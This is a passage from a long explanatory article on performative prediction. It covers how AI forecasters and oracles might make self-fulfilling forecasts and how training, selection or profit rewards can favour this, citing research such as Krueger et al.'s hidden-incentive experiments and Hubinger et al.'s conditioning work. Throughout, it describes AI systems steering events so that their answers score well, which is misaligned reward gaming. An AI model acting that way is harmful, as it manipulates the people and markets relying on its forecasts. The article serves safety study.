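A predictor could also approach a fixed point in other ways. It might simulate itself simulating itself, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. Each outer layer then predicts what would follow from the inner layer's answer, which can move the forecast a step closer to a fixed point. Or the operators might keep asking the same question, and the predictor might learn each time what it said before and how people responded. Even two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could approach a fixed point if each received the other's forecasts. In the discussion under the follow-up, Maxwell conceded that the revisions might not always converge, but he still expected a good search for the most plausible story to tend towards a fixed point.

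These routes produce self-fulfilling answers, but unlike a score-maximising forecaster, they don't favour the most predictable outcome. Whether the bank survives depends on where the revisions start.

### Drift towards answers that come true

Kosoy gives a simple model in which drift has a direction. She points out that a system predicting something as long as a president's speech cannot list the probability of every possible speech, so it makes sense for it to sample one from its predicted distribution. Language models also usually produce text by sampling.

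Kosoy's model has just two outcomes. If the system predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The system doesn't know that its predictions have any effect, and only tries to learn how often each outcome occurs. If it predicts B with frequency *f*, B occurs with frequency

*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*),

which is greater than *f* unless *f* is already 1. The system sees more B than it predicted, adjusts, and eventually predicts B every time.

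Suppose the developers start with a system that only predicts A and repeatedly refit it, each time to a fresh batch of outcomes. B makes up 1% of the first batch, half after 69 batches, and 95% after about 300. Accuracy rises only from 99% to 100%. If predictions of A always came true and predictions of B came true 99% of the time, the system would end up predicting A instead. A one-point difference in how reliably people follow a prediction is enough to determine which outcome the system brings about, even if that outcome is much worse.

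Confirmation from users can also mislead the developers. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the people it learns from, such as an app's existing users. In the worst case, those users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. Developers who look only at existing users would then see an excellent record, but could infer little from it about the model's accuracy for anyone else. The paper also finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

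### What each kind of training rewards

Much of the 2019 disagreement turned out to be about how the developers train the machine. Lukas Finnveden argued that if they grade its live forecasts once the outcomes are known, training will favour versions that find fixed points. Maxwell replied that he had meant training on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that the machine probably wouldn't steer in that case. But he warned that people might grade live forecasts while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

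The bankruptcy example shows why the difference matters.

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on a fixed set of training examples. Suppose the network has a single parameter, its announced probability *p* that a firm will fail, and the training examples are records of similar firms, 30% of which failed. The slope of the average squared error is 2(*p* − 0.3), so *p* moves towards 0.3 from either side. None of these firms failed because of what the network said, so no adjustment can reward the network for causing a failure.

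Even on live data, the standard gradient calculation leaves out the effect of the answer because, as Finnveden notes, it treats the data as constant. If the network in the bank-run example announces the fixed point of 90%, the slope that the algorithm computes, 2(*p* − *f(p)*), is zero, so the network stays there on average. The full slope also includes *f′(p)*(1 − 2*p*), which the algorithm never computes. This term is about −0.51 here, so raising the announcement would reduce the error. Gradient descent on live data can still drift, like the system in Kosoy's model, because the network's answers change the data for the next update.

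Reinforcement learning does take into account an answer's effect on the outcome. The network tries different answers, and training makes it give the ones that earned more reward more often. If people read the answers, "fail" earns 0.9 on average and "survive" earns 0.8, so the network learns to say "fail". Reinforcement learning often uses gradient descent too, so knowing that developers used gradient descent isn't enough to tell whether training rewards steering.

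Suppose a company is choosing between two networks that forecast whether firms will survive. Network A always predicts survival, and network B always predicts failure. On the old records, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. The company still tests both by publishing each network's forecasts for a different hundred firms, and it keeps the one with the better record. Because the published forecasts affect whether firms survive, A is right about 80 times and B about 90 times, so B wins with a probability of about 97%. Neither network has learned anything about influence, and nobody at the company needs to want bankruptcies for B to be selected.

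If the company instead publishes only A's forecasts and tests B on the same hundred firms without publishing B's, only about 20 of the firms fail, so B loses badly. Selection therefore rewards steering only if each candidate's own answers can reach people before the outcome is settled. Testing new models without publishing their answers is a simple precaution, although it would also reject a model whose forecasts were correct only because people had read them.

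Suppose the developers train two networks on the old records and then stop updating them. One has learned to estimate how often such firms fail. The other has learned to pursue accuracy itself, by choosing whichever answer will be marked correct. Both say "survive" for every firm in the training data, so their scores are identical and training doesn't favor either. After deployment, the second network might predict that investors will read its answer. It would then say "fail" for the first firm, because that answer has a 0.9 chance of being marked correct, compared with 0.8 for "survive".

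In an online post about the research behind *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Rubi Hudson lists similar ways a model could come to predict performatively. A model might search through predictions and choose the one with the best expected score, either because the developers built it that way or because it learned to. Selection pressures other than gradient descent could also favour influence. In population-based training, developers train many models side by side and keep the more successful ones. Economic competition could have the same effect, because customers who switch to the forecaster with the best record make the same choice as the company that keeps network B. Finally, a model trained only on historical data might generalise to performative prediction once its predictions start to affect events, especially if the data show other forecasters influencing events.

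Hudson considers internal search both the most likely and the most dangerous of these. It is probably the most dangerous, since it could work on the first question, before developers have any record to check. It is less clearly the most likely, because it requires a model that understands its readers and cares about its score, while selection can favour a network as crude as B.

### What short-sightedness prevents

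A common reply to these worries is that the learner may be myopic, meaning that its training gives it credit only for the present question. Suppose an oracle can choose between two answers. The first is right 80% of the time, but its clients then ask a hard question that the oracle gets right 50% of the time. The second is right only 70% of the time, but it leads the clients to ask an easy question that the oracle gets right 90% of the time. Over both questions, the oracle can expect 1.3 correct answers if it gives the first answer and 1.6 if it gives the second. A myopic oracle would give the first, because it considers only its accuracy on the present question.

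Demski distinguishes this kind of long-term strategy from self-fulfilling prophecies on individual questions, which a myopic machine could still make, as in the bankruptcy example.

Language models are unusually myopic during pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word of existing text. At this stage, a model can't make the rest of a document trivial to predict by starting a long row of zeros, because the document doesn't change to match the model's guess. If the real next word is "bank", guessing "0" only increases the error.

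Quintin Pope makes a similar point in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had worried that systems trained to predict things such as human preferences would look for ways to make their predictions easier. Pope answers that such systems aren't optimising for long-term accuracy in that way. He is right about what pretraining rewards. His argument is weaker when companies choose among finished models, and it doesn't rule out a model that has learned to pursue accuracy for its own sake.

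Myopia may also fail when people feed a model's output back into it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers a chain in which each prediction becomes part of the next question. A model that optimized the accuracy of only one prediction, but had no information about which step of the chain it was at, might still give early answers that made later predictions easier. This requires a rather odd kind of self-interest, and is more a reason for caution about such chains than a forecast of what current models will do.

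### Language models that learn from the past

Hubinger and colleagues ask how a model trained on historical data will behave once its own predictions can affect events, which is the question raised by the two networks with identical scores. Training gave the model no incentive to account for the effects of its predictions, because they never changed anything in those data. It gave the model no incentive to ignore such effects either, because the data contain no case where its prediction should have changed the outcome and didn't. The data do contain many examples of people reasoning about how forecasts, including their own, will affect events, and a model could learn to reason in the same way.

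A habit that makes a model more accurate in training could plausibly lead it to steer. A model makes fewer errors on historical data if it uses all available information relevant to the next observation. After deployment, the model's own answer is also relevant, so a model that applies the habit consistently would take its answer into account.

How much harm this does depends on what the model does next. It might make a rough guess about the effect of its answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider this case unclear but not necessarily dangerous. Or it might search for a prediction that stays true once people have read it, which would favor outcomes that are both stable and likely. In their example, people ask a model trained on past share prices and news to predict a stock's price in a year, and they trade on its answer. The model predicts a fall, people sell, and the price falls. Everyone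 might prefer a higher price, but each shareholder who believes the forecast is still better off selling.

People could reject forecasts of bad outcomes when they control whether those outcomes happen. Hubinger and colleagues object that this would favour predictable futures that merely look good, and that people are poor judges of the distant future. They also warn that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. This is a far more extreme case than a stock forecast, and it would require a model with enormous influence. They assume only that some models might plausibly maximise accuracy, not that models generally will.

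Hubinger and colleagues' remedies mostly change the question put to the model. Developers can ask it to predict a world in which nobody sees its output, as with a counterfactual oracle. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told to assume that they did might infer that something strange had happened, such as a deceptive AI system having already taken control. Ignoring the output would be less strange if people had committed in advance to do so whenever a random number generator produced a certain result. Even then, other AI systems could predict what the model would have said and tell people, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the question probably has to exclude powerful AI systems altogether.

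Maxwell's follow-up similarly proposes asking what would happen if people ignored this predictor and every comparable one, and then what would happen if they took a particular action. Bunthut had suggested asking only about actions that people would take immediately, before learning anything new. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives this approach some formal support. If the forecast is conditional on observed facts that separate it from the outcome, the outcome's distribution no longer depends on the forecast, and a correct forecast exists again. But the paper also proves that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit that forecast, so the forecaster may not gain by giving it.

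Developers could also ask only about times before they built the model, which its answers cannot affect, but this would rule out most of the questions people want a forecaster to answer. A more ambitious goal is a model that never considers the effects of its predictions, a property called consequence-blindness. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether ordinary training would favour it, partly because a prediction can have effects in so many ways, through its readers, other AI systems, and the questions people ask next. The Scientist AI proposal later turned a related idea into a formal requirement on training.

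In 2019, Maxwell could set reinforcement learning aside as a different kind of design, but this is now harder to do for forecasting systems. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a language model writes its own reasoning and forecasts for many questions, and is then trained further using these and the actual outcomes. The paper cites as an inspiration DeepSeek's R1, a model that learned mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

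Learning from outcomes in this way doesn't by itself reward steering. If the model makes several private forecasts of one event and the developers compare them all with the same recorded outcome, no forecast gets credit for changing it, just as network B got no credit in the silent test. But if the developers later retrain the model on forecasts they sold to clients, a forecast can get credit for changing the outcome, even though the training code is the same.

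## An experiment with learners that can change their own data

Developers might hope to stop an oracle from influencing later questions by training it to do well only on the present one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such training works. They rewarded very simple learners only for immediate results, but let them make their later tasks easier by giving up a little immediate reward. The learners almost never did this under ordinary training, but many did once the researchers added a second training process that compared whole learners and copied the best ones.

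"Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. A Cambridge reading group gave an example when discussing an earlier version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2019). An agent that predicts when someone wants coffee learns that the person drinks it in the morning, so it wakes them up when they try to sleep in. Some shifts of this kind are welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts.

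Krueger and colleagues studied which training methods lead a learner to exploit its effect on the data when nobody wants it to. They call an incentive revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would adopt the rewarded behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. For example, memorising the answers to an exam would raise students' marks, but students who never see the paper in advance have no way to learn to do this, so their incentive is hidden in roughly this sense.

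### A game against the learner's own past

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

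Defecting now earns ½ more than cooperating, whatever the learner did last time, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A learner that considers only the present reward should therefore always defect, which earns −½ per step in the long run, while one that values later rewards equally should always cooperate, which earns 0. If the next reward counts for a fraction *γ* of the present one, the learner should cooperate when *γ* is greater than ½.

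Krueger and colleagues set *γ* to zero, so the learners were supposed to defect. A learner fails this test if it cooperates more often than it defects, even though cooperation is usually the good outcome in a prisoner's dilemma.

The other test is closer to forecasting, and models a forecaster that gives a worse answer now to get an easier question later. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers and loses the square of each error. Both numbers average zero, the first with variance *σ*² and the second with variance 1, so the best predictions for that step are 0 and 0. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. An honest learner has an expected loss of 1 + *σ*² per step. A learner that always predicts slightly over 0.5 for the second number loses about 1.25, because the worse prediction adds 0.25 but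 removes the *σ*² loss on the first number. If *σ*² is 1, this reduces the loss from 2 to 1.25.

### Which learners failed

The basic learner in the game uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Its policy is one adjustable number that sets its probability of defecting. The basic learner in the forecasting test adjusts its two predictions by gradient descent. Both basic learners passed.

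Krueger and colleagues then put each learner inside an outer loop of population-based training. After every *T* steps, the outer loop replaced the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changed the learning rates. It ranked the learners only by their results on the last step before the comparison. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. Large populations often failed both tests, and failure was more common when comparisons were frequent.

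The paper plots most of the cooperation rates as curves, but it gives some counts for the control experiments:

| Learner in the game | Outer loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost never cooperates |
| REINFORCE | Population-based training | Often cooperates if the population is large and comparisons are frequent |
| REINFORCE | A second REINFORCE process, rewarded for the total over *T* steps | Some cooperation when *T* is more than 1, none of note when *T* is 1 |
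| Q-learning | None | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs, after a special start |

All of these learners had *γ* set to zero, and the rewards were the same throughout, so someone who checked only the objective could not have told the learners that passed from those that failed.

### How selection finds the hidden incentive

The inner process compares two actions taken from the same position, and defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating. The outer loop compares learners whose earlier actions put them in different positions. A habitual cooperator earns 0 and a habitual defector earns −½, so the outer loop keeps the cooperator.

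This doesn't require the outer loop to add up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues show why with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. The outer loop compares them after every step. When one learner switches to defecting, it earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns ½, but the original earns −½ because it defected last time. If the outer loop keeps selecting this way, both learners will soon have defected on the previous step too. They then earn −½ while the remaining cooperators earn 0, and copies of the cooperators begin to replace them.

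Learners can fail here for two reasons. An outer loop that rewards the total over several steps can give a learner credit for sacrificing some reward now. The second REINFORCE process works this way, which is why it needs *T* to be more than 1. Cooperation also tends to be correlated with high rewards even when only one step counts, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago.

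Q-learning can fail through correlation alone. Here the learner estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that have followed it. If its previous action were equally likely to be defecting or cooperating, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But the learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its defections follow defections and most of its cooperation follows cooperation. This pulls the average for defecting towards −½ and the average for cooperating towards 0. In the failing runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. In three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

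To get this result, the researchers gave the learner a false memory of having defected twice in a row and been punished for it, and started the game as though it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. Still, the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, so they weren't just due to slow learning. *Non-myopia stories*, an online post, claimed that nobody had shown far-sighted behaviour without an outer loop, and a reader replied with this Q-learner as a counterexample. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies the theory of similar learners in problems where an action's payoff depends on the agent's policy as well as on the action.

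A more capable system might arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But suppose the agent thinks that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and its score for the present episode is −9, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and its score is 0. The agent may then refrain without caring about the future. No experiment supports this argument for a trained system, but it shows why myopic training might not produce myopic behaviour.

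### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Each learner in the game normally has its own copy of the environment, which stores that learner's last action. With context swapping, each learner moves to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of any sacrifice it makes goes to the next learner to use the copy it left.

Suppose one learner cooperates and all the others defect. Without swapping, the cooperator earns 0 and the defectors earn −½. With swapping, the cooperator always enters an environment where another learner has just defected, so it earns −1, while the learner that follows it earns ½. The outer loop therefore copies the follower and removes the cooperator.

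In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the basic learners. It also prevented Q-learning from ever settling on mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. That counts as a pass, but the rate is high for learners that gain nothing by cooperating.

To apply this method to oracles, developers would need several separate groups of clients to swap the oracles between. An oracle would then gain nothing by leading its clients to an easier question, because another oracle would answer it. Swapping would not be possible for a forecast that the whole market reads, because there is only one market. Swapping also would not help in the bankruptcy example, because the reward arrives before the oracles change places.

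### A simulated news service

The paper's larger experiment models a service that recommends news articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which type of article they will click on, and the service uses that prediction to choose the top article. The more the user likes that article, the more often users of that type come back. Their interest in the article's topic also grows, whether or not the user liked the article.

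The network's task is to predict clicks accurately. It can do this by learning what users like, but clicks would also be easier to predict if its audience became more uniform. The researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which selected them by accuracy every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

With selection, accuracy rose faster and further. The mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

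Some of this would happen under any recommender, because the researchers programmed users to react to what they see. The evidence for an effect of selection is the difference between the two groups. Accurate recommenders may attract and influence users more however they were trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the selected networks changed their users more than the others did, and at low accuracy they changed them less. This supports the paper's conclusion that selection rewarded influence, at least among the more accurate networks. The general pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The researchers also call their model "an extremely crude representation of reality".

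Context swapping failed here. It made little difference to how much the users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy of the environment works the same way, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything. The simulated audiences, however, drifted apart, so a network that had adapted to one was badly prepared for the next. Real groups of clients would presumably drift apart too.

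### From small learners to an oracle

A company that chooses between forecasters by their live records, like the one in the previous section, is running an outer loop, but a much weaker one than the experiment's, which compared up to 1,000 learners as often as every step. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects current reinforcement learning to favour defection in situations like this game, because it gives credit to individual actions. The commenter sees a risk of cooperation mainly where developers select among whole policies. The REINFORCE results fit that view.

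The tests cover only influence from one step to the next. In the bankruptcy example, the answer affects the reward for that same answer, so a learning method could pass both tests and still produce self-fulfilling forecasts.

It is also unclear how the results would scale. A learner whose policy is a single number cannot plan or understand its situation, so its cooperation is evidence only of what selection favoured, not of any goals. The researchers also built in an easy means of influence, since one simple action changes the next step immediately and with certainty. An oracle's effect on its clients' later questions would be delayed and noisy, so selection might never act on it. However, a capable model might work out the effect from what it knows about people, without thousands of trials.

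### Attempts with language models

Murphy and Kinniment (2022) made an early attempt to test language models in *Steering behaviour testing for non-myopia in language models*. They asked models to choose with equal probability between option A and option B, where one might be offensive or false and the other harmless. Three of four InstructGPT models, early OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, favoured the letter of the harmless option. Both letters are harmless in themselves, so the models seemed to be avoiding the words that would follow the other letter.

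The test used over 1,000 prompts, but Murphy and Kinniment built them from only about 32 sets of options and 25 templates. They also found a simpler explanation for the results, which is that the offensive text already appeared in the prompt beside its letter. This could make a model less likely to choose that letter even if it considers only the next word. They concluded that the test couldn't show whether a model was short-sighted. The test also measured how a model steers its own text, which is quite different from steering events.

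*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma test on language models. The difficulty is giving a model the short-sighted goal. Explaining the goal in a prompt would make a failure hard to interpret, because the model might only be imitating far-sighted people from its training data. The post instead favours fine-tuning the model on immediate rewards in the game itself, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But a model dangerous enough to worry about might recognise the test, especially as the paper describing it is probably in its training data. The post reports no results, and searches of research papers from 2024 to 2026 found no published run of the test on a language model.

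The closest recent result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which fine-tuned language models to predict their own behaviour. The models got better at this, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour they were predicting. On one set of questions, it made them behave more like other models, so even a predictor that used only the group's average behaviour became more accurate. Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the models becoming easier to predict.

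Nothing in the result suggests that the models were exploiting the coffee predictor's trick, although it looks similar. A change in behaviour can be a side effect of fine-tuning, whether or not it helps the predictions. Researchers could test for exploitation by scoring one group of models against their behaviour after each round of tuning and another against a fixed record of their earlier behaviour, then checking whether the first group became more predictable than the second.

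## Forecasting models and search engines in use

Hundreds of millions of people ask search engines and chatbots questions, and fewer pay for AI forecasts. Researchers have measured how some of these answers change what people do, and published training methods show which rewards an answer could affect. Neither kind of evidence shows whether any of these systems selects its answers for their effects.

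### Search results and clicks

A search engine answers a question with a ranked list of pages. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click on. They collected about 57,000 searches over five months from more than 80 people who had installed a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results alone or rearranged them, for example by swapping the first and second.

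Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the researchers combined a demotion with adverts or shopping boxes, clicks fell by up to 66%. The sample of people is small, but they were randomly assigned, so the difference is hard to explain by anything except the page's arrangement.

The study uses a measure called performative power, which is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by switching from its present algorithm to one of a given set of alternatives:

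PP = max over *a* of the average over *q* of E|*z*₀(*q*) − *z*_a(*q*)|.

Here *q* is a search, *z*₀(*q*) is what the user does under the current algorithm, and *z*_a(*q*) is what the user would do under alternative *a*. The experiment gives a lower bound because the researchers tried only a few arrangements. The definition also applies to an oracle. In the bankruptcy example, changing the oracle's answer from "survive" to "fail" raises the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.9, so its performative power over the firm is at least 0.7. Performative power measures only the ability to influence outcomes, since the formula doesn't include what the system is rewarded for.

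If a search engine learned from raw clicks, whichever page it ranked first would get more clicks because of its position, and those clicks would seem to justify the ranking. Engineers were dealing with this mild form of the self-fulfilling answer long before anyone built a language-model forecaster, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite a large literature on correcting click data for the bias.

Google now often places an AI-written summary above its results. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Those data are observational, so the gap could partly reflect the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem in an experiment, registered as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, that hid the summaries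 from randomly chosen users. They reported on the website ProMarket that, among more than 1,000 people observed for two weeks, showing a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without a click by 34.5%.

People who stop at the summary see no competing answer, so the summary presumably has more influence on what they do next. But the experiment measured only browsing, so it doesn't show whether summaries can influence events like bank runs.

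### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasts are closer to the oracle problem, because some of their readers also vote in the election. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied this with a voting game in *Projecting Confidence* (2021). They gave 1,171 participants $15 each, assigned each to one of two teams, and let them pay $1 to vote for their team. Participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

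A chance of winning that was 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one that was 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 points. The vote share had no detectable effect.

In a separate experiment with 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described a candidate as either expected to get 55% of the vote or having an 87% chance of winning. The two forecasts were equivalent given the polling error the researchers assumed. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while people who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%. So an oracle could affect its readers by choosing between two accurate ways of stating the same forecast, and a scoring rule that checks accuracy would not penalise either one.

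The game doesn't show that forecasts change who wins, because participants on the leading team reacted much like those on the trailing team, and the result stays the same if turnout falls equally on both sides. Westwood and colleagues suspect that in the 2016 presidential election the effect was stronger among Hillary Clinton's supporters, because outlets with liberal audiences gave more prominence to forecasts that she would win. If so, the forecasts were partly self-defeating, and a score-maximising forecaster would have moved its announced probability towards 50%, like the one that predicted the wheat glut.

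Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. They also cite field experiments that used postcards to tell voters how close a race was and found no effect on turnout, though nobody could check whether the voters had read the postcards. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), for example, studied the 2010 elections for governor.

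An accident in 2018 came closer to isolating the effect of a forecast on a market. On the night of the congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The forecast probably contributed, though traders could see the same partial counts and may have made the same mistake. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that researchers need events of roughly this kind to separate the influence of prediction-market prices from that of polls and news, which the existing literature can't yet do.

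### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Outages are the best natural experiments for answers from AI systems. An outage is a little like an erased run of the counterfactual oracle, since people want answers and don't get them. The working paper *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looks at 21 occasions in 2023 and 2024 when ChatGPT failed completely during US trading hours. For 2,340 stocks, it compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days.

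During ChatGPT outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Prices also moved together less. The largest common movement explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at other times, and the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%. According to He, this is because ChatGPT gives many investors similar answers, so they make similar trades and their mistakes no longer cancel out. Researchers at Singapore Management University also studied outages and found that trading fell by roughly 10% of its average volume.

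The results from the outages are good evidence that access to ChatGPT's answers changes markets, but they don't show which answers had the effect, or whether any forecast moved the price it predicted. The data didn't include what people asked, what ChatGPT replied, or who then traded, and investors may have been asking for summaries of the news rather than predictions.

There is much less evidence about dedicated AI forecasters. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that such forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because some customers use them when trading. That is plausible, but it is only his impression, and his company sells such forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers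 and markets, but it does not measure any instance of this.

### Which training signals an answer can reach

Whether a system gains from effects like these depends on how its developers train and select it.

| What the developers reward | Can the answer change it? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of existing text | No, the text is already written |
| Accuracy on questions already resolved | No, the event is over |
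| Accuracy on open questions | Yes, if anyone can act on the forecast in time |
| Good reasoning, graded before the outcome | Only by impressing the grader |
| Agreement with a market price | Yes, if traders see the forecast before the price is recorded |
| Trading profit | Yes, through the price and the outcome |
| User approval | Yes, the rating is a reaction to the answer |

Most AI forecasters start from the first row. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes the typical forecaster as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The general model learned mostly from text that its answers couldn't affect, as in the diagram for supervised learning. Newer models also learn from web pages written after people had read older models' answers. That could cause the kind of drift Kosoy described,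 but the training doesn't reward any answer for having influenced those pages.

Training on resolved questions is just as closed. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier projects that did this. One trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 110,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and the other trained a model with 120 billion parameters on about 10,000 questions. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could also search the web during training, but could not see anything published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, its error was 0.254, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about a twentieth of the cost.

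All three projects reward the model with the Brier score, also called the quadratic score. If the filter on web pages leaked, a model could look up the answer, which would ruin the training, but it still couldn't change the answer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes startups that rerun their forecasters on snapshots of old data to see which instructions would have worked best, and those forecasters can't change the answers either.

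#### Training on events that haven't happened yet

FutureWorld trains models on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. At eight each evening, the model searches the web and forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The following evening, the system looks up what happened, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model. On average, about 36% of the questions have no usable answer by then, and the system discards them. Han and colleagues trained three small open models this way for eight days, and the models' accuracy and calibration generally improved.

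The paper describes storing the forecasts, not publishing them, so the arrow from the answer to the world is missing. A company that ran the same code and sold the forecasts each evening would put it back. (Not for the temperature in Dallas, obviously.)

Even then, the training algorithm would weaken the incentive to steer. It makes four forecasts of each event and compares them with one another, so all four face the same outcome. Suppose the company published one of the four at random in the bankruptcy example:

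- If one forecast says "fail" and three say "survive", the firm fails with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, so training usually favours "survive".
- If they split evenly, the probability is 0.55, which slightly favours "fail".
- If three say "fail", the probability is 0.725, so training usually favours "fail".

Training would mostly strengthen whichever answer the model already gave more often, much as the fixed point that the bank forecast reached through repeated retraining depended on where it started. A model that had first learned from old records, and so nearly always predicted "survive", would probably keep doing so. But an algorithm that published and graded one forecast at a time would push it towards "fail".

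#### Graders and market prices

Outcomes arrive late and are noisy, so some developers reward the research and reasoning behind a forecast instead. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. If a grader scores the reasoning before the event, the system has no reason to influence the event. But the system can gain by impressing the grader, and accuracy raises its score only as far as the grader can recognise it.

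*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends rewarding forecasts for agreeing with prediction-market prices as well as with outcomes. It describes an earlier scheme in which, if the market gives an event a 60% chance and the event happens, any forecast between 60% and 75% counts as correct. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), describes a trade-off between variance and bias in the two signals. For the incentive to influence, when the price is recorded matters more than this trade-off. A forecast can't affect a price recorded before it was made, but it may have moved one recorded after traders read it. A price is also usually easier to move than the event it refers to.

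#### Trading profit

A reward for profit can create a much larger incentive to influence the outcome than a reward for accuracy. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the firm in the bankruptcy example fails, and costs 30 cents because the chance of failure without a forecast is 0.3. If a system buys the contract and then publishes "it will fail", the chance of failure rises to 0.9 and the system's expected profit is 60 cents. If it instead bets on survival at 70 cents and publishes "it will survive", the chance of survival rises to 0.8 and its expected profit is only 10 cents. Saying "fail" therefore earns the system 50 cents more on a $1 contract, whereas with a reward of 1 for accuracy it earned only 0.1 more.

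The example doesn't account for large purchases raising the price, and a system whose forecasts stay private could influence people only through its trades. But a company that publishes forecasts and uses its trading profits to decide which version of the system to keep should worry more about this problem than about the exaggeration that proper scoring rules encourage.

AI systems trade on prediction markets. According to Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch has earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi, and a developer at its competitor Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. These profits could come from skill at spotting wrong prices or from luck, so they are not evidence that anyone influenced the events being bet on.

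#### User approval

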